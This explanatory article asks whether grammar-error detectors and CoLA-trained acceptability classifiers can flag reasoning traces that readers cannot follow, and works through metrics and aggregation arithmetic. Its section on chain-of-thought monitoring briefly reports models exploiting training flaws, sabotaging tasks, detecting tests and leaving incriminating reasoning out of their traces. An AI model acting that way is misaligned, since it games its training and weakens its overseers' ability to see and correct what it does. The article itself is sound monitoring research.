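# Grammar and acceptability scores applied to the reasoning text of language models

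## Grammatical, acceptable and followable text

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, if three pens cost $2 and a model is asked the cost of twelve, it may first write that twelve pens make four groups of three, then that four groups at $2 come to $8. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) recounts that users once elicited such text by telling a chat model to "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write a trace before answering. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from twelve open models. The average trace length per model ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens (the words or smaller units of text that a model reads and writes).

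Some reasoning text is hard to read, and two kinds of existing tool might flag it automatically. A grammatical-error detector marks words or spans that break a rule of standard usage. An acceptability classifier estimates the probability that a sentence sounds right to a competent speaker. Both were trained on human prose. Whether either tool can identify a reasoning trace that a reader cannot follow depends on how grammar, acceptability and followability relate, and text has one of these properties without the others more often than one might expect.

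### Why people read traces

The most obvious reason to follow a model's reasoning text is to check its work. A reader who sees only a wrong total knows that something failed, but the text may show, for example, that the model counted five groups of pens instead of four.

A second reason is to watch for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, points out that when models exploit a flaw in their training or sabotage a task, their traces often contain explicit statements of this, such as "Let's hack". It adds that traces can give early signs that a model pursues goals its developers would reject, and can expose faulty evaluations, for instance when a model has memorised the test or detected that it is being tested.

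The structure of Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, gives a reason to expect traces to be informative. While a Transformer computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This means the trace must contain some of the needed information, but a person may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use ordinary tokens with private meanings, but they think current models mostly do not, because training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words the way people do.

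OpenAI tested how much reading the trace helps a monitor, using thirteen evaluations in which the monitor predicts some property of a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace.

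### What answer-only reward leaves alone

Much of the training that produces reasoning models is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final result and does not grade the text leading to it. The model writes a complete attempt at a problem, a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) formalises this, with τ as the whole attempt, from the problem statement to the last token, and r(τ) as its reward. Training maximises the average of r(τ) over problems and the model's attempts at them. It is outcome-based when r(τ) depends only on the final token of τ.

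Under an outcome-based reward, two attempts that end in the same token receive the same reward, whatever comes before it. A clear derivation of $8 gets the same reward as a page of scrambled words that happens to end in $8. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "outcome-based" describes what the reward is attached to, and that the score itself may come from an exact-match check, a learned judge or a program. In each case the reasoning is unconstrained, so opaque or convoluted reasoning can receive full reward.

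Training that puts no direct pressure on wording can still affect it indirectly. Wording that makes a correct answer more likely will become more common, because attempts containing it are rewarded more often. Korbak and colleagues describe other indirect effects. The same weights produce the trace and the visible answer, so training the answer to score well with a judge may also change the style of the trace. A penalty on length may lead a model to skip steps. None of these pressures is directed at readability, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on outcome rewards drifted away from legible English.

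Developers do not always keep the reward away from the reasoning trace. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says that it aims not to grade chains of thought but accidentally did so in some training runs, and that it found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar admission from Anthropic that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. So for a given commercial model, the claim that the reasoning text was never graded during training describes the developer's intent and may not be quite true.

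### Grammaticality and acceptability

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of a language, and acceptable if a competent speaker judges that it sounds right. That judgement depends on grammar, but also on meaning and on how hard the sentence is to process. People often use the two words interchangeably. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, found that experiments labelled "acceptability judgment tasks" use the same technique as those labelled "grammaticality judgment tasks".

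Their examples show that grammaticality and acceptability can differ. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical, because "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow and the sentence has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", but hardly anyone accepts it. Conversely, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many listeners until they try to say what it means. The first half sets up a comparison between numbers of people, but the second half gives no number to compare. Leivada and Westergaard argue that speakers match a sentence against familiar patterns only up to a point, and that this one matches well enough to be accepted.

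Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a third case, and the one most similar to the problems in reasoning traces. It is grammatical and easy to parse, yet most linguists rate it as doubtful or worse because its parts do not make sense together. An error detector that looks for broken rules would find nothing to mark, but a tool that predicts acceptability might give it a lower score.

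How much meaning counts towards acceptability depends on who collects the judgements. The main source of labels for English is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). It holds 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, usually by the linguist who published it. Some faults of meaning make a sentence unacceptable, as in "Kim persuaded it to rain". The compilers excluded sentences that are odd only because of knowledge about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". They also excluded violations of schoolroom rules, such as ending a sentence with a preposition, which an error detector for standard usage may well mark.

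Acceptability judgements are also noisy. When Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics doctoral students to judge 200 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with the published label on 13% of them. They attributed about two percentage points of this to scanning errors in the sources, and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. Grammaticality is no more reliable a measure, because nobody can observe it directly and linguists infer it largely from acceptability judgements.

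### Followability

A trace is followable if a competent reader can see from it how each step leads to the next and to the answer. The tools here treat grammaticality and acceptability as properties of single sentences, but followability is a property of the whole trace and depends in large part on how the sentences connect.

The literature has no settled term for followable text. "Legibility" is the common one, but Roytburg and colleagues found that earlier authors had used it for different things, including whether a weak checker can catch a bad answer, whether a human can read the text, and whether an AI judge finds meaningless passages in it. The nearest match to "followable" is a combination of two measures, both of which a followable trace needs, from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A large language model grades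 each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person can understand the reasoning, and on coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

Emmons and colleagues tested their grader by deliberately damaging good traces. Deleting paragraphs or an important step substantially lowered the coverage score but often left the legibility score high, because the remaining sentences were still readable. Another manipulation replaced words with nonsensical alternatives but kept the grammatical structure. This, like encodings and invented languages, lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deletion and word replacement can both make a trace hard to follow while leaving its grammar intact, so a grammar score may miss either kind of damage.

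A trace can be easy to follow and still be wrong. If a trace miscounts twelve pens as five groups and arrives at $10, a reader can catch the mistake because the steps are easy to follow. Traces that reach the correct answer can also be hard to follow. Roytburg and colleagues measured something close to followability by giving weaker models increasingly long opening portions of correct traces and recording how often those models then got the answer right. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve models at 81%, came eleventh on this measure. Across models, accuracy had a mildly negative correlation (−0.39) with usefulness to a weaker reader. Small language models are an imperfect stand-in for human readers. A weaker model can also get the answer right just because the trace has already stated it, but the ranking stayed much the same when the researchers used only the portions before the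 answer first appeared.

### One problem in four versions

The four traces below illustrate the possibilities with the pen problem, in which three pens cost $2 and the model must find the price of twelve. All four end in the right answer, so they earn the same outcome-based reward.

- Full prose: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs $2. Four groups therefore cost four times $2, which is $8."
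- Telegraphic: "12 pens = 4 groups. $2 each. So $8."
- Garbled: "Groups the so twelve of cost each pens four is three makes $2 the $8."
- Well-formed but empty: "The price is known. The total follows from these facts. The total is $8."

Telegraphic text omits articles, subjects, linking verbs or other words that the reader can supply. The clipped version here includes every step of the calculation but takes a little work to read. "$2 each" could mean each pen or each group, and the reader can tell that it means each group because the previous sentence mentions groups and twelve pens at $2 each would not cost $8. The garbled version uses real English words, most of them from the full-prose solution, but their order is ungrammatical and no reader could recover the argument from them.

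Each sentence in the empty version is grammatical and would sound fine to a native speaker, with none of the clash of meanings that makes green ideas suspect. But the text leaves out how many groups there are and what to multiply. It would probably earn full marks for legibility and almost none for coverage on the rubrics of Emmons and colleagues. Roytburg and colleagues make the same point with a one-sentence trace, "the answer is 5", which is short and free of repetition but which most people would not call a reasoning trace.

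| | Followable | Not followable |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-formed** | Full prose: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs $2. …" | Empty: "The price is known. The total follows from these facts. …" |
| **Not well-formed** | Telegraphic: "12 pens = 4 groups. $2 each. So $8." | Garbled: "Groups the so twelve of cost each pens four …" |

"Well-formed" here means meeting the standard of ordinary written English, which the tools learned. A grammar or acceptability score reflects the difference between the rows, but someone who wants to monitor a model cares about the difference between the columns.

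A score can be expected to be right in the two cells where the rows and columns agree, high for full prose and low for garbled text. It may be wrong in the other two. A low score for the telegraphic trace would be a false alarm, since a reader can follow it. This is a real risk because tools trained on complete sentences have had little telegraphic text in their training data. Warstadt and colleagues even expanded the fragments among their examples into full sentences before adding them to CoLA. A high score for the empty trace would be a miss, since no reader can get from its premises to its answer.

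The table also gives a rough idea of how useful a score could be at best. A tool that detected ill-formed text perfectly would judge followability correctly for every trace in the full-prose and garbled cells, and incorrectly for every trace in the other two. Such a tool might work well if training degrades text mainly by scrambling it, but better grammar detection will not help if training mostly clips text or leaves smooth sentences that contribute nothing to the reasoning. Which of these happens has to be tested, and may differ between models.

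### Why an automatic score is attractive

Cost is much of the reason to use grammar scores, even with two cells in doubt, instead of having people or large models read traces directly. A person needs many minutes to read a trace of several thousand tokens carefully, and a training run produces enormous numbers of traces. Emmons and colleagues call their grader inexpensive, and it is compared with human reading, but it still needs a capable language model to read every trace in full. Roytburg and colleagues object that measures relying on strong models or human annotators are poorly suited to cases where money is short or the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. A grammar checker or a small sentence classifier costs far less to run.

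The second attraction is repeatability. A fixed tool with fixed settings always gives the same text the same score, so a developer could score traces from successive stages of training and attribute any change in the scores to the traces. Human judges disagree, as the doctoral students did over CoLA. A prompted grader changes whenever someone revises the prompt or the underlying model, and Emmons and colleagues describe theirs as preliminary and still under development.

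Finally, these tools don't need an answer key or a worked solution to compare the trace with. Good traces for the same problem can differ greatly. Someone might solve the pen problem by working out that one pen costs two-thirds of a dollar and multiplying by twelve, and a comparison with the four-groups solution would lower the score even though the reasoning is sound. A classifier trained on CoLA judges each sentence alone, so it can score a trace for a problem that nobody has yet solved, but it cannot detect whether the sentences are relevant to the problem.

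## How error detectors and acceptability classifiers produce a score

An error detector marks individual words, and the marks then have to be converted into a score, for instance by dividing the number of marked words by the total number of words. An acceptability classifier returns a number directly. A detector's score is easier to check because a developer can see which words caused a poor result, whereas a classifier's probability comes with no explanation.

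### Rules and token labels

The oldest error detectors are lists of rules that people wrote by hand. LanguageTool, a widely used open-source checker, works largely this way. It splits a text into words, labels each word with its possible parts of speech, and searches for patterns its contributors have described, such as "each" followed by a plural noun. When a pattern matches, the checker marks the words and often suggests a replacement.

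A rule finds only the errors that its writer anticipated. The garbled version of the pen problem begins "Groups the so twelve of cost each pens". The rule about "each" would catch "each pens", but much of the rest might go unmarked. People rarely write strings like "twelve of cost", so nobody has had a reason to write rules for them. An error detector could therefore undercount the errors in a thoroughly scrambled sentence.

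Token labelling replaces the rules with a model trained on corrected text, where the corrections show which words were wrong. The model uses the whole sentence to give each token a probability of being an error, and tokens above a threshold are marked. Nobody has to anticipate each error pattern, but the output shows only where an error is, not what is wrong.

### Correction systems

Other systems propose a corrected sentence, and each difference from the original counts as a detected error. *GECToR* (2020) presents a well-known system of this type, which gives each word a tag instead of writing a new sentence. The basic tags keep the word, delete it, replace it with a particular word (3,802 tags), or add a particular word after it (1,167 tags). In "he is waiting your reply", for example, "waiting" should get the tag that adds "for".

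GECToR also has tags for general changes, because some errors follow a regular pattern and a separate tag for every affected word would be wasteful. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) lists them as changes of case, singular or plural, and verb form, and the merging or splitting of words. A dictionary supplies the required verb form. The seven-word sentence "Twelve pens makes four group of three" would need two such edits, one turning "makes" into "make" and the other turning "group" into "groups".

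Choosing tags takes much less computation than writing a sentence word by word. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) describes GECToR as up to ten times as fast as systems that rewrite the sentence. This difference would matter when scoring traces of several thousand tokens.

The number of edits also depends on two settings outside the network. One adds a fixed bonus to the "keep" tag, so that the system changes a word only when an edit scores well above leaving the word alone. The other blocks edits unless the estimated probability of an error is high enough. *GECToR* reports a bonus of 0.20 and a minimum probability of 0.50 for the version built on the language model RoBERTa, and 0.35 and 0.66 for the version built on another model, XLNet. An edit count for a reasoning trace therefore partly reflects settings tuned on another kind of text.

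Researchers commonly count and classify the edits with ERRANT, a program that aligns the original sentence with the corrected one, groups the differences into edits and uses rules to assign each edit a type. It would label the change from "makes" to "make" as a subject-verb agreement replacement, and the change from "group" to "groups" as a noun number replacement. For traces, the types may be more useful than the total number of edits. Missing articles are normal in telegraphic text and seldom stop anyone from following it, while word order errors are more worrying, so a developer could weight the two differently.

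### Precision, recall and F0.5

To grade a correction system, researchers compare its edits with those of human annotators. Let TP be the number of its edits that match the annotators', FP the number that do not, and FN the number of annotators' edits that the system failed to make. Precision is the share of the system's edits that were right, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that it found:

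Precision (P) = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall (R) = TP / (TP + FN)

A system can usually raise one at the expense of the other by changing its thresholds, so a ranking needs a way to combine them. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (2019), which tested taggers on data from a 2019 competition in correcting learners' English, reports F0.5 as the competition's main measure:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R) = 1.25 × TP / (1.25 × TP + FP + 0.25 × FN)

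The second form shows why F0.5 favours precision. A wrong edit adds 1 to the denominator and a missed error adds only 0.25, so one wrong edit lowers the score as much as four missed errors. A system with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 gets an F0.5 of about 0.67. Swapping the two values lowers the score to 0.44. This weighting suits software for language learners, since a wrong correction can teach a mistake, while a missed error leaves the learner no worse off.

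The F0.5 weighting is less suited to monitoring, because a system tuned for it will leave many real errors unmarked. High precision also gives little protection against false alarms on reasoning traces. The annotators were correcting towards standard written English, so expanding "$2 each" into "Each group costs $2" would be a good edit by their standard. But the reader could already follow the original, so the edit would count towards precision and also contribute to a false alarm.

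### The text that detectors learn from

Much of the training text for these systems comes from people learning English. The standard collections include exam scripts, university students' essays, and posts from a website where native speakers correct learners' writing. Because human corrections are scarce, developers often also insert artificial errors into correct sentences. *Encode, Tag, Realize* used public data containing only 4,384 faulty sentences with their corrections.

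With so little data, a restricted set of edits can be an advantage. In that experiment, a tagger predicted corrections more than seven times as accurately as a model that wrote out the whole corrected sentence. The second model had too much freedom to learn the task from so few examples. But a restricted set also leaves out many corrections. The 500 phrases that annotators had added most often could produce only 40% of the training corrections.

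GECToR has a similar limit with spelling. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary* points out that GECToR can correct a misspelling only if the intended word is in its output vocabulary, and that it has to learn the many possible misspellings of each word. If training led a model to invent words or corrupt existing ones, GECToR might have no tag to correct them, and a count of its edits could miss them.

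Learners' essays also differ from reasoning traces in purpose. Learners try to write complete sentences, and their typical mistakes are a wrong preposition, a missing article or a verb in the wrong form. A reasoning trace may not be meant to consist of complete sentences. A developer could train GECToR further on corrected traces, if anyone produced them, but *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* warns that such specialised training may erase some of what the system learned earlier and lower its performance on general tests.

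### The labels in CoLA

Acceptability classifiers for English learn mostly from CoLA, a corpus of linguists' example sentences. Warstadt and colleagues took the sentences from 23 publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and a 1967 dissertation on the movement of question words. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable.

Most unacceptable sentences in CoLA are near-copies of acceptable ones with one identifiable fault, unlike the mistakes of a careless writer. For example, a linguist who wants to show that "butter" takes a direct object will put "Betsy buttered the toast" beside "Betsy buttered at the toast". The sentences differ only in the word "at", so that word must be what makes the second one unacceptable.

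This makes CoLA a demanding test of grammatical knowledge. Most of its unacceptable sentences look normal, so a classifier cannot do well just by noticing that a sentence looks strange. The garbled pen trace has faults almost everywhere, and few sentences in CoLA resemble it. It may be easier to detect than "Betsy buttered at the toast", but CoLA's labels don't test this directly.

In a separate stage of training, Warstadt and colleagues had networks distinguish real sentences in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, from fakes. Some fakes came from a language model, and others were real sentences with some of their words shuffled. Networks with only this training had limited success on CoLA, and did worse than similar networks that also learned from its labels. Recognising scrambled text and recognising a single grammatical fault appear to be related skills, but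 a score on one only weakly predicts a score on the other.

The labels are also all-or-nothing. Linguists sometimes put one or two question marks beside a sentence to mark it as doubtful. The compilers dropped the mildly doubtful examples and labelled the more doubtful ones unacceptable, which affected fewer than 3% of cases. Because a classifier trained on these labels gets no examples marked as half acceptable, an output of 0.6 reflects uncertainty about which label applies. It may not mean that people would find the sentence 60% acceptable.

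### From labels to a probability

Most current classifiers start from an encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that has already learned a great deal about language by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text. To score a sentence, the classifier splits it into tokens and the encoder turns these into a list of numbers representing the sentence as a whole. A small final layer combines the numbers into a single value z, which the logistic function converts into a probability:

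p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the final layer together. With y = 1 for an acceptable sentence and y = 0 for an unacceptable one, training reduces the average of this loss over the labelled sentences:

Loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives an acceptable sentence a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, the loss is about 0.1, but at a probability of 0.1 the loss rises to about 2.3, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training. Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues (2022) trained BERT this way in *RoMe* and used the resulting probability as one of three parts of a score for machine-written sentences. The other two parts measured how close a sentence was to a reference sentence in meaning and in structure.

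A classifier gets most of its grammatical knowledge from its earlier training, and the labels seem mainly to teach it how to use that knowledge. When Warstadt and colleagues varied the number of labelled sentences from 100 to 8,551, they concluded that as few as 300 were enough for their classifiers to learn much of what they learned from all 8,551.

### Accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Rony and colleagues report that their classifier correctly classified 80.6% of the CoLA test sentences from publications absent from its training data. About 69% of the sentences from those publications are acceptable, however, so a program that accepted every sentence would be right more than two-thirds of the time.

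The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Here TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels, around 0 for predictions unrelated to them, and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose 70 sentences out of 100 are acceptable, and a classifier accepts 63 of those and rejects 15 of the other 30. It is right 78% of the time, but it accepts half of the unacceptable sentences, and its MCC is only 0.44. If a classifier accepts every sentence, the formula divides by zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention.

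### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

CoLA has two test sets. The in-domain set takes its sentences from the same 17 publications as the training data, and the out-of-domain set takes them from six others. The difference between a classifier's scores on the two sets is a small-scale measure of domain shift, the main concern when a classifier is applied to reasoning traces.

The best network that Warstadt and colleagues trained in 2018 reached an MCC of 0.341 in domain and 0.281 out of domain. BERT raised both scores considerably. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 48 copies of BERT on CoLA, varying only the order of the training sentences. Training all 48 took about ten hours on a graphics processor, or about twelve minutes each. The average MCC for 47 of them was 0.601 in domain and 0.537 out of domain.

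| | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2018 network (Warstadt and colleagues) | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| BERT, average of 47 copies (Juneja and colleagues) | 0.601 | 0.537 |
| Linguistics doctoral students, individual average (Warstadt and colleagues) | 0.644 | 0.738 |
| The same students, majority vote (Warstadt and colleagues) | 0.695 | 0.815 |

The comparison with people is rough, because the students judged only 200 sentences. BERT comes close to an individual student on familiar sources but falls well behind on unfamiliar ones, where the students' own scores were higher. On average, a student matched the students' majority verdict 93% of the time and the label published by the linguists 86% of the time. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore sometimes disagree with most of the students.

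The drop in a classifier's score on unfamiliar sources varies. Warstadt and colleagues divided the publications in five other ways, and in one of them their networks did slightly better out of domain than in domain. The 48th copy of BERT also scored unusually well out of domain, at 0.576, although its in-domain score of 0.600 was ordinary. A developer choosing a classifier for traces therefore cannot rely on the in-domain score. All the CoLA test sentences are examples from linguistics publications, so even the out-of-domain scores reflect a much smaller change than moving to a model's notes on a mathematics problem.

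### A classifier built for style transfer

Researchers have applied the CoLA classifier from *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) to reasoning text. Krishna and colleagues were studying systems that rewrite a sentence in another style, for example turning a tweet into Shakespearean English, and they needed to check whether the output was fluent. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, ten measured fluency automatically, and nine of those used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text.

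Krishna and colleagues objected to perplexity because it has no upper limit and tends to give good scores to unnatural sentences made of common words. They instead used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on CoLA to label each sentence acceptable or unacceptable, and reported the percentage labeled acceptable.

They supported the classifier by showing that it passed most of the reference sentences in their test data. It passed 89.7% in a dataset of formal and informal English, and 79.1% in a dataset of Shakespeare's plays and modern versions of them. This is limited evidence, because a program that passed every sentence would score higher, and the classifier rejected about one in five of the human-written sentences in the Shakespeare data. On the same dataset, it passed 85.2% of the rewriting system's output when the system chose the most probable word at each step, so the output scored as more fluent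 than the human-written sentences.

Krishna and colleagues warn that their fluency scores could mislead on a larger collection of styles, because the classifier often labeled even the original sentences in some styles unacceptable. This seemed to happen in styles with varied vocabulary and sentence structure, such as Romantic poetry and James Joyce's writing, which are unlike the sentences in CoLA.

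*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, later used this classifier without further training. It also used perplexity, the measure the classifier had been built to replace. The classifier had not been adapted to reasoning text, so what it had learned about well-formed sentences came from RoBERTa's general training and the linguists' examples.

### Machine-generated sentences

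CoLA contains no sentences written by language models, but its Russian counterpart, *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022), does. It has 9,837 sentences from linguistics publications and grammar exams, and 3,608 from nine models that translated or paraphrased text. Native speakers judged whether each machine-made sentence was acceptable, and students of linguistics and philology then classified the faults in the unacceptable ones. The classifiers were trained only on the sentences from publications and exams, so the machine-made sentences test how well they handle a new kind of text.

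The best classifier, a Russian version of RoBERTa, had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.53 on both the linguists' sentences and the machine-made ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to score model output. But the human judges did better on the machine-made sentences, with an MCC of 0.67 compared with 0.57 on the linguists' sentences. Mikhailov and colleagues attribute this improvement to the fact that some machine text is obviously unnatural.

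The classifier did worse on some types of fault than on others. RuCoLA's "hallucination" category covers nonsense, pointless repetition and incomplete translations, such as a sentence meaning "Luke stops luck from doing this".

| Sentences in the RuCoLA test set | Correctly judged by the classifier | Correctly judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Unacceptable: sentence structure | 66.8% | 80.1% |
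| Unacceptable: "hallucination" | 63.4% | 84.5% |
| Unacceptable: word forms | 44.4% | 81.5% |
| Unacceptable: meaning | 37.1% | 57.1% |

The classifier was slightly better than people at accepting good sentences but much worse at rejecting bad ones. This may be partly because about three-quarters of the sentences in its training data were acceptable, which made accepting a sentence the safer guess. CoLA has a similar imbalance. The weakest result was for errors of meaning, which even people caught only 57% of the time.

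Mikhailov and colleagues also classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable by applying a cut-off to a language model's probability for each sentence, adjusted for length. This method caught 77.4% of the "hallucination" sentences, more than the trained classifier, but it accepted only 36.5% of the good sentences. A monitor built this way would raise false alarms on most normal text.

These results are several years old. The encoders have at most a few hundred million parameters, and the machine-made sentences came from small translation and paraphrase models whose typical mistakes may differ from those of a current reasoning model. A large language model asked directly whether a sentence is acceptable may well do better than any classifier described here, though it would need far more compute. The results still matter for reasoning metrics that use classifiers of this generation, including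 the one Golovneva and colleagues adopted.

### What the labels never covered

CoLA's labels apply to one sentence at a time, so a classifier trained on them is not trained to penalize the empty pen trace for citing facts that never appeared. Corrections to learners' essays are also mostly local. An annotator fixes the verb in a sentence but does not usually check whether the sentence supports the conclusion.

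Formulas and code are largely missing as well. CoLA uses only the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, and examples with rarer words were reworded, with "detaches" replacing "unscrews" in one case. The classifier has not been trained on labeled examples like "12 pens = 4 groups" or a line of Python. It still returns a probability for them, because its final layer has no output for "not applicable". That probability depends on whatever resemblance the network finds between the input and its training sentences.

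The data also lacks notes, because the compilers expanded the fragments they found. It rarely includes self-interruptions either, because linguists' examples and exam essays are finished text, from which writers have normally removed such changes of mind. A reasoning trace may contain "Twelve pens make five groups, wait, no, four", which many readers would find easy to follow and even helpful, since it shows the error being corrected.

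New labels could fill some of these gaps. The CoLA experiment suggests that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a network to use what it has already learned. If so, a few hundred labelled notes and equations might reduce the false alarms. The annotators would have to decide whether to label a line by the standards of written English or by whether a reader can follow it. In the second case, both the annotators and the classifier would need the surrounding lines.

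## From sentence scores to a score for a whole trace

A classifier trained on CoLA scores one sentence at a time, so to score a whole trace, a developer has to split it into units, decide what to do with the parts that are not English prose, score each unit and combine the scores. A short working example is tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.metrics.cola*, a module in a Python library. It splits a text into sentences with a standard splitter, passes each one to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on CoLA, and returns the average probability. It does not treat equations, code or foreign words differently from other text.

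Each of these choices can make the score indicate a fault that isn't in the trace, or hide a real one. Much of this follows from arithmetic alone.

### Splitting the trace

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one reasoning step. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of dividing reasoning text: by token or sentence, by paragraph, dynamically (for example, according to the model's uncertainty), and by prompting a language model to mark the steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work splits the text at every blank line. It notes that this can break up code, multi-line algebra or a list of cases, and that it works poorly when a model uses few blank lines. *StepWiser* (2025) adds that it can separate an explanation from its equation. If a model writes "Four groups therefore cost" and puts "4 × $2 = $8" below a blank line, the classifier receives an unfinished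 sentence and may give it a low score, even though the original text was fine.

A language model could find better boundaries, but Wang and colleagues warn that its divisions vary from one attempt to the next and that it may alter the text. Altered text is a serious problem for a grammar score, because a model that corrects the wording as it copies may remove the errors the developer is looking for. Wang and colleagues instead cut the text only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence.

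The sentence is the natural unit for an acceptability classifier because it was trained on single sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also favour sentences in *Thought Anchors*, because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for hard mathematics problems. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Roytburg and colleagues studied twelve models, and the highest average trace length was 5,716 tokens, which would be about 196 sentences at that rate. The calculations below use 200.

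Splitting by sentence can also hide garbled text, because a long garbled stretch may lack full stops and so count as one sentence. Suppose a trace has 199 clean sentences of 20 words each and one garbled stretch of 300 words with no punctuation. The stretch makes up 7% of the words but counts as one sentence in 200. If the clean sentences each score 0.95 and the garbled stretch scores 0.05, the average is 0.946. Weighting each score by word count would lower the average to 0.887.

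### Equations, code and other languages

The simplest policy is to score everything, as tau-eval does, although the resulting probability means little for an equation. Because the splitter relies on sentence-ending punctuation, it may also join a column of equations to the next sentence and lower that sentence's score.

Deleting the equations causes a different problem, because it can leave sentences ungrammatical. For example, "Each group costs $2, so 4 × $2 = $8" becomes "Each group costs $2, so". A developer could keep the sentence grammatical by replacing the equation with a stock phrase such as "this holds". But a scrambled equation such as "4 = × $ 8 2" would get the same phrase, so the score would no longer reflect the error.

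Passages in another language are harder to handle, because the developer may want to detect them. The legibility rubric of Emmons and colleagues includes whether all the reasoning is in the language of the prompt, although a trace in another language can still earn full marks for coverage. Deleting these passages would hide the switch, but keeping them would mean judging grammatical Chinese with a classifier trained on English examples. It is probably better to report the share of text in each language separately, along with the share of the trace that the grammar score ignores. The second figure matters because the score for a trace that is 60% equations may be based on less than half of it.

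### Averaging dilutes damage

Suppose 190 of a trace's 200 sentences are clean and score 0.95, and the other ten are garbled and score 0.05. The average is:

(190 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.905

An undamaged trace would score 0.95, so ten unreadable sentences lower the average by only 0.045. In general, the average falls by the share of damaged sentences multiplied by the drop in score for each, here 5% × 0.90. If those ten sentences contained the crucial step, nobody could follow the argument, but the trace would still score above 0.9. The Grammar score of Golovneva and colleagues is also an average, taken over reasoning steps.

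Harmless changes can lower the average just as much. If thirty sentences are in readable shorthand and score 0.65 instead of 0.95, the average is again 0.905, and a developer who sees only the average cannot tell the two traces apart.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, does better here because it gives very low scores more influence. It is 0.82 for the trace with ten garbled sentences and 0.90 for the one with thirty sentences of shorthand. But it also magnifies the effect of the classifier's confident mistakes. If the classifier mistakenly gives one clean sentence a score of 0.0001, the geometric mean of 200 sentences falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

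Omitting the root gives the plain product of the sentence scores, which mostly measures the length of the trace. Fifty sentences that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.077, and 200 such sentences have a product of 0.000035.

The choice of rule can change which trace scores highest. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared these rules using process reward models, which score each step of a solution for correctness. For each problem, Zheng used each rule to select the best of 32 candidate solutions. With one of the scoring models, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of 500 mathematics problems, from the same step scores. The number of correct answers hardly differed, at 372 for the product and 369 for the geometric mean. Acceptability scores may behave differently, but two developers with the same classifier could plausibly rank the same traces in different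 orders if they used different rules.

### The lowest score depends on length

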